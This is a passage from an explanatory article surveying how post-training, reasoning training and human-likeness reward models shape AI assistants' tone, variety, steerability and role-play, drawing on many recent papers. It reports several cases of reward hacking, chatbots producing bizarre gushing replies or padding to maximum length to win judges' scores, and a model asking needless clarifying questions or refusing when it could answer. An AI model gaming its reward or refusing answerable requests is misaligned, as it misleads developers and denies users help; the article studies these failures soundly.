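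Reinforcement learning can still narrow answers to the kind of problem it rewards. Instruct's last stage removed 37 per cent of the base model's variety on GSM8K, the largest loss on that task from any single stage other than supervised fine-tuning. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), reinforcement learning on the same problems reduced the variety of a model's answers in all three repetitions, whereas fine-tuning the model on its own outputs increased it. Reinforcement learning also doesn't reliably restore variety lost earlier. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that the range of solutions shrinks quickly during supervised fine-tuning and doesn't recover in later reinforcement learning. Think's average gain of 4 points is at most weak evidence against this.

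All these results are far more about content than tone, which embeddings barely capture. The wording score would detect a switch from "so sorry" to "ugh", but it would detect any other rewording just as readily.

### When the model can no longer switch

A narrow default matters less if the model changes its manner when someone asks. Dierking and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of loss, either of which could happen without the other. In default collapse, a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective. In steerability loss, the model gets worse at taking another perspective when the user explicitly asks for it.

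The experiments trained models towards one side of a cultural divide and tested whether they could still take either side when told to. One question, for example, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. A model counts as steerable on it only if it chooses the detailed plan when told to value predictability and the open itinerary when told to tolerate uncertainty. Before training, Llama 3.1 passed this test on 88 per cent of new questions. It passed on 27 per cent after 48 training steps, each on a single question, and on 0.9 per cent by the end of training.

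The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. An LLM judge rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the requested view. When the instruction went against the training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side. The model had picked the trained option in multiple choice regardless of the instruction, but it could evidently still write an argument for the other one. Since people mostly want prose from an assistant, users would notice less of a loss than the multiple-choice figures suggest.

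#### Can't or won't?

A model that fails to switch may be unable to identify the answer that fits the other view, or may be able to identify it but still give its usual answer. To test this, Dierking and colleagues described a view and asked the model which of two answers expressed it. Llama 3.1 identified the right answer for both views on 76 per cent of questions before training and 11 per cent afterwards. Most failures to switch came with a failure to identify the right answer, so inability seems to be the more common problem.

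They then trained the narrowed model only on these recognition questions. Recognition rose to 94 per cent and steerability to 95 per cent, and the model still chose the trained side by default 90 per cent of the time. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so practice on one may have helped with the other. The result is still encouraging, because a fairly small amount of extra training restored the alternative without removing the default.

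The DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini also separate the two losses. The default collapsed almost completely at every strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but steerability stayed above 80 per cent under the strongest penalty and fell below 25 per cent under the weakest. A developer might therefore be able to set a firm default with little loss of the alternatives. But when Dierking and colleagues used RLHF on Llama 3.1 and tested it in prose, the loss depended on the length of training, and some models with a strong penalty ended up less steerable than those with the weakest, for reasons that aren't clear.

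#### When raters disagree

Real raters disagree, so for some of the RLHF runs Dierking and colleagues reversed the preference on a random 25 or 45 per cent of the training questions. Under the weakest penalty, the model chose the majority's side on 93 per cent of questions after training on a 75–25 split, and on 92 per cent after training on unanimous preferences. The dissenting quarter had almost no effect because the reward model had sided with the majority on nearly all questions, including new ones.

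With a 55–45 split the figure was 70 per cent, whereas the formula for an ideal reward model predicts near-certainty. A 55–45 majority corresponds to a score gap of about 0.2, but the reward models learned median gaps of 0.01 or less, and on many questions they scored the minority's answer higher. A reward model's failure to learn a slight preference can thus protect some variety by accident.

### Does the same happen to tone?

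Dierking and colleagues tested values such as individualism and tolerance of uncertainty, not politeness or formality. They trained each configuration once, on a deliberately one-sided signal, whereas a company's post-training combines many aims. The effect was also smaller on a second set of questions, taken from political surveys, where Llama 3.1 was steerable on 31 per cent of questions, compared with 46 per cent in the first set.

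Still, a polite default could spread as widely as the trained values did, because the choice between formal and casual language comes up in every subject, just as the choice between the individual and the group does at work and at home.

A near-total loss of steerability seems less likely to carry over to assistants. People often ask them for a particular style, and training data that includes such requests is less one-sided than the data in these experiments. When Sargent asked for something casual and warm, the model produced it. When a model fails to follow such a request, a researcher could apply Dierking and colleagues' distinction by showing it two messages to Sam and asking which is blunter. A model that answers correctly but still sends the apology has a different fault from one that can't tell which is blunter.

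More direct evidence comes from *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which measures how far a model's replies adopt the user's variety of English. Post-training reduced this adaptation in widely used models and in models with published training recipes. In one example, a small Olmo 2 model received a request in African American English. It replied in Standard English both after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, using none of the user's "keep", "been" or "y'all". A larger Olmo 2 model's replies moved only slightly towards a stigmatised variety when an instruction or persona called for one.

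That looks like a loss of steerability in register, but it may not always be a fault. An assistant that starts saying "y'all" because the user did could seem friendly or mocking, and a developer might reasonably prefer one that doesn't copy the user's dialect. It is harder to think of a reason for a model not to follow a plain request to be brief with Sam.

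## What training for reasoning does to conversation

GPT-4o and the tuned Llama 3 models already had the assistant register, and none of them was a reasoning model. Reasoning training therefore can't be the original cause, but it could make the register worse. This is hard to test because "reasoning training" can mean reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, imitation of another model's written-out reasoning, or practice at thinking before each reply. A commercial reasoning model may combine all of these with ordinary assistant tuning, so we can't tell which of them changed its register by comparing it with an older chatbot.

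### Rewarded answers and copied reasoning

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, in an idealised setting, that reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while imitation keeps only the strategies in the demonstrations. If a puzzle can be solved by algebra or by trial and error, a program that checks only the result rewards both methods, but a model that copies a teacher's solutions is shown only the teacher's method. In the paper's experiments, a Gemma 3 model and a Qwen3 base model imitated the same Qwen3 teacher. The Gemma 3 model lost skills in far more areas than the Qwen3 model, whose writing was closer to the teacher's from the start. Imitation wasn't always worse, though. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the Qwen3 imitator beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

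Two papers studied models trained on mathematics alone. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that imitation and reinforcement learning both weakened models on tasks that don't call for reasoning, but reinforcement learning did less damage. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed a model's internal activity least. This fits the Olmo 3 results, where Think lost most of its variety while learning to imitate two other reasoning models, but RL-Zero kept nearly all of its own.

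The length of training also matters. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) confirms that imitating mathematical reasoning helps little in other subjects after short training, but reports a different result after longer training. It also argues that models pick up surface patterns such as verbosity before they learn to reason well. A model trained only briefly could therefore become long-winded without reasoning much better.

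Rewards for correct answers can also change the visible text. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three small Qwen3 models trained with their optional thinking mode turned off. As the models' accuracy improved, their replies became longer and more reflective, and came to resemble what they wrote with thinking on. The paper concludes that much of the improvement came from reviving reasoning habits the models already had. Such habits would be tiresome for a user who only wants a text message written, but the experiment used tasks with a correct answer, and the habits may not spread to casual requests.

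*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics lag behind ordinary tuned models in chat. It also reports that models chatted better when they learned to think about ordinary requests, with rewards based on human preferences. Thinking itself is therefore not the obstacle, and the lag more likely comes from a lack of practice at conversation.

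### Do social traits get in the way of reasoning?

Reasoning and sociability might conflict, so that any training for one would reduce the other. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) report a "suppression advantage", meaning that models with weaker social traits do better on complex problems. They continued training the Llama 3 8B base model on 11 collections of text, such as court opinions, literary classics and technical forums, each with about 69 million tokens. They then gave every version a multiple-choice personality test and two exams of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro.

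Their main example is the version trained on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the code site GitHub. It scored 2.91 for extraversion and 2.88 for agreeableness, compared with 3.33 and 3.07 for the original model, and did better on the exams than most other versions. Wang and colleagues suggest that people on technical forums use "I" and "you" to correct mistakes rather than to be friendly, and that the model learned to leave out the niceties.

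The rest of their data hardly supports a general advantage. The original model had the highest extraversion of all 12 and scored highest in 11 of the 14 subject groups. On the harder exam, extraversion correlated *positively* with scores, at 0.43 in science and mathematics and 0.48 in social science. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that very expressive and very subdued models both do well, while those in between do badly. Twelve versions of one base model are too few to establish such a pattern, and the extra training may simply have damaged some versions more than others.

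Wang and colleagues call the version trained on mathematical writing a "Polite Lecturer", which sounds a lot like the assistant register. It scored highest for agreeableness, at 3.14, which they trace to the cooperative "we" of mathematical papers ("We denote..."). But the label comes from questionnaire answers and word counts in the training text, so we don't know whether the model's replies were polite. Its training also involved no rewards for correct answers and no assistant tuning, so we can't learn from the study what either does to a chatbot.

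### Reasoning models in character

In role-play, a model has to drop the assistant register and talk like a particular character. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) tested 24 models on six role-play benchmarks. Seventeen of the models answered both directly and after writing out a chain of thought.

| Benchmark | Main task | Scoring | Usual effect of a chain of thought |
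|---|---|---|---|
| CroSS-MR | Choose a character's motive | Correct choices | Worse |
| SocialBench | Mostly multiple-choice questions about a character | Correct choices or exact matches | Worse |
| HPD | Reply as Harry Potter | Word overlap with a reference reply | Worse |
| CharacterEval | Reply as one of 77 characters, in Chinese | Reward model | Worse |
| InCharacter | Answer personality questionnaires in character | LLM judge | Better |
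| RoleBench | Answer questions in character | Word overlap with a reference reply | Better |

To find out why a chain of thought did harm, the researchers examined sets of 50 cases in which one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did worse with it. They give two explanations. One is diverted attention, because the model has to solve a problem and play a part at the same time. The other is style drift, in which the structured, formal language of the reasoning carries over into the character's lines.

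Style drift is the explanation closest to the popular complaint, but it can't account for all the results. On CroSS-MR, models only choose between motives, so a formal tone doesn't lower their scores, and most of SocialBench is similar. Diverted attention could explain the losses on these benchmarks. Neither explanation predicts that a chain of thought would help on RoleBench and hurt on HPD, since both use the same kind of score.

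Feng and colleagues also tested reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, and found that they generally did poorly. Other models, fine-tuned on R1's outputs, did worse than the models they started from. This second comparison is more informative, because o1-mini differs from an ordinary chatbot in many ways besides reasoning. It is also further evidence against imitation in particular.

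The paper's example is less convincing. When someone tells the pirate Jack Sparrow that his boat is gone, GPT-4 Turbo answers directly that it is only "temporarily misplaced". Feng and colleagues prefer this to o1-mini's reply, which expresses pity for whoever was foolish enough to steal the ship. But o1-mini's reply also includes "mate" and ends with "savvy?", so it is hardly formal. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or earlier.

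### More thinking in newer models

A cleaner test varies only how much one model thinks. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini 3.5 Flash as part of a pilot study. They had models play eight types of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, in conversations with five customer-service agents. They described each customer either in the usual way, with traits and example phrases, or by specifying how often the customer should hedge, ask questions, use "lol" and so on.

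The main measure is the chance that two conversations by the same type of customer look more alike, in spelling and small words, than two by different types. A score of 0.5 means the types are indistinguishable. With the usual descriptions, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.41 at its low thinking setting and 0.48 at its high one, and with specified rates it scored 0.42 and 0.48. More thinking didn't make the customers sound more alike, but it didn't make the types distinguishable either.

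The choice of model mattered more. With specified rates, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.67 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.65, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 0.41. The specified rates mostly brought back habits that assistants normally avoid, such as capitals and chat abbreviations, but barely changed how closely politeness followed the instructions. Some of the courtesy was a repeated "Thank you so much!" Each model held only five conversations per customer type with each agent, so small differences between scores mean little.

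Other studies also find little benefit from thinking. *OmniSimulator* (2026) tests how well Qwen3 models simulate real users' behaviour with thinking on and off. Thinking gave little or no consistent improvement, and the thoughts were often generic justifications that ignored the person's state of mind. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests whether models can work out what people believe or feel. On one benchmark, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.648 and the ordinary version 0.705. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini got worse with more reasoning effort. But a chain of thought helped ordinary models, and limiting the length of reasoning helped reasoning models, so the problem seems to be long reasoning.

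Greater skill doesn't solve the problem either. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) finds that models' ability to stay in character has little to do with how good they are at tasks. Some solved formal algebra while playing a primary-school pupil. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 set up a new device for a user who distrusts social media, they completed every screen correctly but chose photo-sharing and public feed apps. These are failures of choice rather than tone, but they resemble a well-written text to Sam that sounds nothing like its sender.

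### A lively argument behind a plain reply

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found more signs of conversation in the chain of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B than in that of ordinary tuned models from the same two families. This is the reverse of what we would expect if rewards for correct answers made models' language impersonal. The comparison covered 8,262 problems and used an LLM judge to identify conversational behavior. After adjusting for length, R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart to ask itself a question and answer it, and 21 points more likely to switch to another point of view. The differences were even larger for QwQ, which was also 29 points more likely to contradict itself.

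R1 and QwQ differ from ordinary models in more than their rewards, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained a small base model, Qwen2.5 3B, on puzzles that involve combining a few given numbers to make a target number. Ninety per cent of the reward was for a correct answer and ten per cent for the right format. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent, and the model's text contained more questions to itself and more disagreement with its earlier attempts. It also began to include phrases like "Again no luck" and to use "we" for the model, although none of this was rewarded.

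These habits seem to be useful. In a small model derived from R1, Kim and colleagues strengthened an internal feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" The model's output then contained more questions and shifts of perspective, and its accuracy on the puzzles rose from 27 to 55 per cent. This seems to conflict with the suppression advantage. But "society of thought" is partly an interpretation, because a line like "Wait, that can't be right" could be an exchange between two imagined people or one solver noticing a mistake.

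All of these measurements come from the reasoning, and a lively argument there doesn't necessarily make the reply lively. In the puzzle experiment, a question or an objection was rewarded only if it led to the right number, and the reply was a line of arithmetic. In a chat assistant, example answers and ratings also shape the reply directly, so the model can learn to argue with itself in its reasoning and still write a courteous answer.

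Reasoning can even remove the words that would have made a reply distinctive. When R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", its reasoning included a sensible objection to "deep-seated", since the original had no such word. In the same way, a model writing to Sam could reject "ugh, can't" because it might seem rude, and settle on "so sorry".

In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that private thinking may not reach the user. They made five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, write in a private notepad before every step of customer-service tasks. The models succeeded less often in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and task. GPT-5's success rate on shop orders, for example, fell from 75 to 70 per cent. More thinking didn't reliably lengthen replies, and in several settings it shortened them.

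In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose from an order, but the shop could only cancel whole orders. GPT-4o explained this when it answered without the notepad, but with the notepad it just asked the customer to confirm the cancellation. The notes printed in the paper don't mention the rule, so the model seems to have overlooked it.

Li and colleagues tested whether missing information caused such failures by taking failed conversations and rewriting the reply before the agent's first change to an order or booking. Adding material from the agent's own notes corrected a wrong first change 6.5 per cent of the time, hardly more than padding the reply with extra words (6.1 per cent). Adding facts from a successful run without the notepad corrected it 11.7 per cent of the time, and adding notes from successful runs with the notepad corrected it 16.4 per cent of the time, so thinking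 sometimes produces information the user needs. A simple instruction to tell users about rules, options and consequences raised GPT-4o's overall success rate with the notepad from 52 to 58 per cent.

### Teaching a model to think in character

If formal reasoning spoils a character's voice, one remedy is to change how the model reasons. *Thinking in Character* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Llama 3 8B. First, a larger reasoning model wrote reasoning and replies for characters from films and television, with instructions to account for each character's emotions, experiences, standpoint and motives, and the small model learned to imitate them. In the second step, called reasoning style optimisation, the larger model wrote both factual and character-centred reasoning for each scene. Training then favoured the factual version in scenes that need analysis and the character-centred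 version in vivid, emotional ones.

The table gives results on CharacterBench, where a model trained for the purpose scores replies on 13 measures, including human-likeness and engagement.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Average | Human-likeness | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play examples only | 3.19 | 2.56 | 2.74 |
| Imitates ordinary reasoning | 3.57 | 2.68 | 2.84 |
| The same, without thinking | 3.49 | 2.61 | 2.83 |
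| The same, with forced longer thinking | 3.05 | 2.14 | 2.62 |
| Full method | 3.69 | 2.78 | 2.93 |
| Full method without the style step | 3.60 | 2.76 | 3.01 |
| Full method without the character step | 3.49 | 2.30 | 2.22 |

Imitating ordinary reasoning helped here, although Feng and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on R1's outputs got worse at role-play. The results may differ because Tang and colleagues' examples were themselves role-play. Forcing the model to keep thinking did the most harm. The style step, which should matter most for tone, added almost nothing to human-likeness and slightly lowered engagement. Reminding the model who the character was made a larger difference. One rival method, Neeko, has the same scores as the first version on every measure, which suggests a copying error in the results table.

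Reinforcement learning is also difficult to apply to role-play because there is no correct answer, so an LLM judge usually has to supply the reward. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* that models kept producing stock gestures and lines that would suit almost any character, even as their rewards rose. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model writes several replies to a prompt, and training makes every token of an above-average reply more likely. A stock phrase in a good reply therefore gets as much credit as a line that only that character would say.

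Their remedy, role-aware policy optimisation, gives extra credit to the tokens that depend on the character. At each position $t$, it compares how uncertain the model is about the next token with and without the character's description:

$$s_t = H_{\text{without}} - H_{\text{with}}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. If the description changes the entropy by less than 0.1 in either direction, the token keeps its normal weight of 1. Otherwise, if the reply was better than average, the token's weight rises by the size of the change, to a maximum of 1.2, and if the reply was worse, the weight falls to 0.9. For example, if the description lowers the entropy from 2.00 to 1.85, the token gets a weight of 1.15 in a good reply and 0.9 in a bad one, so the model is less likely to give up a distinctive phrase because of one failure.

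Xu and colleagues combined this with a structured chain of thought that covers, in order, what the other person wants, how the character feels and how much of that they would show, and what they would naturally say, "even if impulsive or suboptimal".

On the role-play benchmark CoSER, GRPO with this chain of thought raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 41.3 to 45.8, but its score for fidelity to the character fell from 37.4 to 34.5. Role-aware optimisation raised the average to 47.7 and brought fidelity back to 37.5, about the same as before training. Fidelity rose from 35.7 to 39.3 for Qwen3-4B. It also rose for Llama 3.1 8B, though slightly more with GRPO than with role-aware optimisation.

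Five doctoral students compared replies in 20 scenes for each of the three models. They preferred the new method to the untrained models 70 per cent of the time and to other reinforcement learning methods 55 to 60 per cent of the time. The benefit of the chain of thought itself is less certain. Without it, the score for role-aware optimisation fell from 47.7 to 44.7 on CoSER, but only from 3.75 to 3.73 on CharacterBench.

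Both methods need a written description of a character, and people texting their friends rarely write descriptions of themselves. The messages Sargent pasted into ChatGPT might serve the same purpose, but the two teams trained their models on invented characters rather than ordinary users.

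## Reward models that score how human a reply sounds

Developers can compare a role-play model's lines with a description of the character, but a casual conversation about dinner has no such description. To train a model on casual conversation, they need a human-likeness reward, a score that rises when a reply looks like a person wrote it.

Zhang and colleagues at NatureSelect, a start-up that makes AI companions, built a reward model to score how human their chatbot Echo-N1 sounds. The same team built the chatbot, its reward models and most of its tests.

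### Where the example conversations came from

The team started from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba that had already gone through post-training, and fine-tuned it on synthetic and human conversations. In the synthetic conversations, one model played the companion and another played the user, while a third decided every five turns whether to change the subject. For the human conversations, pairs of annotators chatted for four or five days, long enough to get past the ice-breaking stage.

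Staff then rewrote robotic phrases in the synthetic conversations. In the human ones, they corrected typing errors, removed verbal tics and sometimes reordered the turns. These are odd edits to make to examples of human conversation, since typing errors and verbal tics are part of how people text. An editor with these instructions might well delete the "ugh" from a message to Sam.

High-quality companion conversations made up only 4.45 per cent of the fine-tuning data, far less than role-play. After fine-tuning, the model did worse on the company's own test of emotional conversation, where an LLM judge preferred its replies to the original model's only 35 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of data and treat fine-tuning mainly as a warm-up for reinforcement learning.

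### Training a judge to tell people from machines

The human-likeness reward comes from a generative reward model. It reads a reply $y$, writes out some reasoning and labels the reply as human or machine:

$$r_{\text{human}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(\text{human} \mid y) > p(\text{machine} \mid y) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A reply either passes or fails, so the chatbot earns nothing extra for sounding *very* human.

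Part of the judge's training data consists of single replies without the surrounding conversation, each labelled as written by an annotator or a model. These teach the judge what human and machine wording look like, but a judge trained only on them can't tell when a reply doesn't fit the conversation. For example, "haha same, my cat does that" sounds human but is a terrible answer to someone whose father has died. When the team trained without context, the chatbot learned to write replies roughly like this, human in style but unconnected to the conversation.

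The team therefore added whole conversations between annotators and replaced the last reply in some of them with a model's. The judge now sees what came before, though it could still ignore that and go by the wording of the reply. To prevent this, the team also took pairs of conversations and swapped their final user messages, leaving the replies where they were. A reply that a person really wrote then follows a message it doesn't answer, and the judge can notice the problem only by reading the two together. (The judge presumably learns to reject these, although Zhang and colleagues don't give the label.)

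One study compared two models trained as judges with general-purpose models that were only prompted to judge. One of the trained judges received only the reply, and the other also received the conversation.

| Judge | Accuracy on the ordinary test set | Accuracy on replies that had fooled a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
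| Qwen3-8B | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, with conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

### The replies that fooled an untrained judge

The last column covers a harder test, made of replies the team saved from its first attempt at training. That attempt used a prompted model as the reward, and the reward kept rising while the chatbot's replies became stranger. One reply, translated from Chinese, dismisses secular morality as a shackle, calls the user a hero and a light, and trails off into "you, my light, you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it human with a confidence of 95 out of 100, explaining that the repetition and broken sentences showed overflowing emotion, which a machine would struggle to imitate.

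Zhang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models judge badly because they themselves "tend to produce generic, polite outputs". That doesn't quite follow, since a model might recognise a voice it never uses. The prompt may also be part of the problem. It listed coherent reasoning and natural fluency as signs of a human, and logical breaks and stiff phrasing as signs of a machine. Current models write coherently and fluently, so a judge following this prompt would call a lot of machine text human. The team describes its work on the prompt as moderate, and a better one might have improved the results.

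The last row is the most surprising because the judge that sees the conversation, which the team used to train Echo-N1, caught fewer than a third of the strange replies, about as many as Claude did. The reply-only judge did better on both tests, but using it as a reward led to severe reward hacking, in which the chatbot polished its wording but lost track of the conversation. There were also few strange replies (the percentages fit a set of about 32), and they came from attempts to score well with a different judge.

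### A separate score for empathy

A second generative reward model scores empathy, because a reply can sound human without being comforting. To make the training data, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro read a conversation, infer the user's personality and current needs, and write five replies ranging from very poor to excellent. The annotator who had taken part in the conversation checked the result. Gemini then rewrote the weaker replies until it had an exemplary reply. The team left replies that scored 4 or 5 unchanged, because Gemini's revisions sometimes lowered their scores to 3.

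During training, the empathy judge compares the chatbot's reply with a mediocre reply that Gemini wrote to the same message, and scores the chatbot's reply 1 if it is better. The empathy reward addresses genericness more directly than the human-likeness reward, because the judge first has to infer what this particular user wants.

The team also fine-tuned WorldPM, a reward model of the older kind, which outputs a number without any reasoning. It was more accurate than the generative judge on familiar pairs of replies (98.0 per cent against 93.3) and on pairs written by another company's model (78.3 against 69.0), but it failed quickly when used as a reward. The better replies in its training data were usually longer, and the chatbot's replies grew until they hit the maximum length. Letting WorldPM compare each reply with a reference only delayed this from about 3,000 training samples to about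 4,000. With the generative judge, the reward rose steadily.

So in both experiments, the judge with the higher test score made the worse reward. The test score measures accuracy only on existing replies, but reinforcement learning pushes the model toward new replies that the judge wrongly scores highly.

### How much did Echo-N1 improve?

The final stage combined the two rewards, with human-likeness scoring everyday chat and empathy scoring emotional conversations.

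| Test | Qwen3-32B | After fine-tuning | Echo-N1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness on CharacterEval | 2.85 | 3.08 | 3.12 | 3.23 |
| Company's test of memory and common sense in conversation | 45.5% | 29.1% | 34.6% | 72.7% |
| Naturalness in simulated conversations, out of 30 | 13.7 | not reported | 21.7 | 27.3 |

Imitating examples raised Echo-N1's human-likeness score on CharacterEval, a public role-play benchmark, by 0.23 points, and reinforcement learning raised it by another 0.04. It's unclear whether the human-likeness reward caused any of the 0.04 gain, because the team doesn't report results for a version trained without that reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had none of this training, scored higher than Echo-N1.

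The results for emotional conversation look much better. An LLM judge preferred Echo-N1's replies to those of Qwen3-32B 80 per cent of the time. In 30 long conversations with simulated users, Qwen3-32B never met the team's standard for helping the user. Echo-N1 met it 14 times according to the paper's text, or 17 according to its case-by-case table. Doubao 1.5 Character, a much larger commercial model, met it 4 times.

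But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the preferred replies in the empathy training data, wrote the replies that Echo-N1 had to beat, and was the main judge in the company's tests. Some of the improvement may therefore be in writing replies that Gemini judges favorably. The results are also somewhat inconsistent, because Echo-N1 beat the original Qwen3-32B more often than it beat the fine-tuned version, even though the fine-tuned version had lost to the original.

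The naturalness score matters most here and has the weakest support. It came from four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Earlier in the paper, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini did worse than chance at telling human replies from machine ones, and they concluded that models like it are unreliable judges of human-likeness. If they are right, the rise in naturalness from 13.7 to 21.7 means little. They mention human evaluation in their conclusion but report no human ratings of Echo-N1's replies.

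The paper reports that Echo-N1 mostly helped people in simulated conversations by analysing their problems, and that its scores for emotional resonance tended to stay negative as the conversations developed. This is odd for a model trained on empathy, and it sounds rather like an ordinary assistant.

### Beam and its regular human ratings

A general assistant can also learn conversation from a generative reward model, as the AI company Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is far larger than Echo-N1, and Reflection built it mainly for code, reasoning and long tasks that use software tools. Reflection trained it to keep a fixed identity as an AI assistant, not to pass for a person. The method is still relevant because Reflection repeatedly compared its reward model's judgments with people's preferences.

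Reflection trained two teacher models from the same starting point. It trained the agentic teacher on code, mathematics and tool use, and the alignment teacher on conversation, safety, accuracy and following instructions. It then used both to train a third model, which is the one users get.

Every two weeks, the company collected new human ratings for the alignment teacher, based on the latest model version's replies to 200–300 prompts. Annotators compared each reply with one from another model and rated it on nine attributes, including coverage, focus, clarity and tone. A good tone suited the context and wasn't "robotic, preachy, sycophantic or condescending". None of the attributes covered whether a person might have written the reply.

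The regular ratings were useful because people's priorities changed as the model improved. At first, people cared most about whether a reply dealt with every part of the request. Later, they cared less about that and more about focus. A reward model fitted only to the early ratings would have kept rewarding thoroughness after people had started to want less padding.

Five annotators rated each pair, but Reflection used only the average of the three who agreed most, which loses some variety of taste. Suppose three annotators like a courteous message to Sam about equally well and the other two prefer a blunt one. The label then includes only the first three ratings, so a three-to-two split looks unanimous in the training data. Dropping outliers makes sense when those annotators are careless, but it also excludes people who simply have different tastes.

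In training, the reward model rated the alignment teacher's reply against a fixed reply from another model, on a five-point scale from strongly worse to strongly better. Scoring replies one at a time had worked less well because the scores bunched together in about a quarter of the range. Reflection also subtracted a penalty for length, since this reward model too was biased toward long replies.

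It took three attempts. In the first, the model's conversation scores peaked early and then collapsed as it learned to exploit the reward model. In the second, its scores levelled off too soon. One problem was that the model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation, because an unrelated part of the training included customer-service tasks that required it to ask questions. Reflection added two graders to stop this. One penalised padding, such as needless follow-up questions and self-validation, and the other penalised asking for clarification or refusing when the model could have answered.

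The final version of Beam narrowly beat GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Reflection's automatic judge predicted that Beam would win 56.5 per cent of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3 per cent. This is much better evidence than Echo-N1's, because people did the rating and their preferences matched the automatic prediction. But the raters chose the better reply overall, so we can't tell how much tone contributed. The prompts used with this reward were also general-knowledge and advice questions, cut down to the user's first message, and so were very different from a text to a friend.

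### How a habit grows or dies out

Reflection also tried to predict which habits reinforcement learning would strengthen. It used the idea from population genetics that whether a trait spreads depends on how common it is and how much of an advantage it gives.

Reflection trained with GRPO, which computes a relative score for each reply by subtracting the mean score of the replies to the same prompt and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose a habit, such as opening with a heading, appears in a share $\pi$ of the model's replies, and let $g$ be the difference in average relative score between replies with the habit and replies without it. Because the relative scores average zero, replies with the habit average $g(1-\pi)$ and the rest average $-g\pi$.

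Each group of replies moves the model in proportion to its average score and to how often it occurs. With a constant $\kappa\eta$ for the speed of learning, the movement is $\kappa\eta\,\pi\,g(1-\pi)$ for replies with the habit and $-\kappa\eta\,(1-\pi)\,g\pi$ for the others. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in the habit's log-odds, $L = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

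If $g$ is positive the habit spreads, if it is negative the habit dies out, and if it is zero the habit stays as common as supervised fine-tuning left it. For a given $g$, the log-odds of the habit change at a rate proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$. This factor is 0.25 when half the replies have the habit and about 0.02 when 2 per cent do, so the log-odds move about thirteen times more slowly in the second case. If $g$ stays constant, a habit rising from 2 to 50 per cent spends roughly three quarters of that time below 10 per cent.

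Teaching an assistant to write "ugh can't" by reward alone would therefore be slow if training on example answers had left the phrase very rare. The factor is just as small at 98 per cent, so a habit found in nearly every reply is equally slow to remove.

Reflection measures $\pi$ and $g$ before reinforcement learning starts, from a few dozen groups of scored replies, and fits $\kappa\eta$ once on a single completed run. A companion equation predicts the average reward $R$:

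$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the spread of rewards among replies to the same prompt. When all the replies score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. A simpler forecast, based only on the best result the starting model could reach in several tries, had a correlation of 0.46. A correlation of 0.79 accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation, which is impressive for an equation with one fitted constant. But the 318 runs test the equation for reward, and there is less evidence for the habit equation. Reflection reports that this equation correctly predicted whether certain bad habits would grow or shrink under different rewards, but gives no success rate.

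The company used such forecasts to try to reduce two habits, heavily templated replies and unnecessary formatting. It filtered data and changed the reward so that $g$ became negative, but it doesn't state how much either habit declined. A related experiment suggests that templates in the examples matter. When Reflection rewrote the chains of thought in its example conversations to be shorter and less templated, the model's conversation score didn't change at first, but it then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning.

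### What happens to conversation when the teachers merge

The final model first learned to imitate examples from both teachers. It then wrote its own replies and learned to match one teacher's probabilities for every next token. The alignment teacher supplied the probabilities for conversation, the agentic teacher for code and mathematics, and either one, with equal probability, for following instructions.

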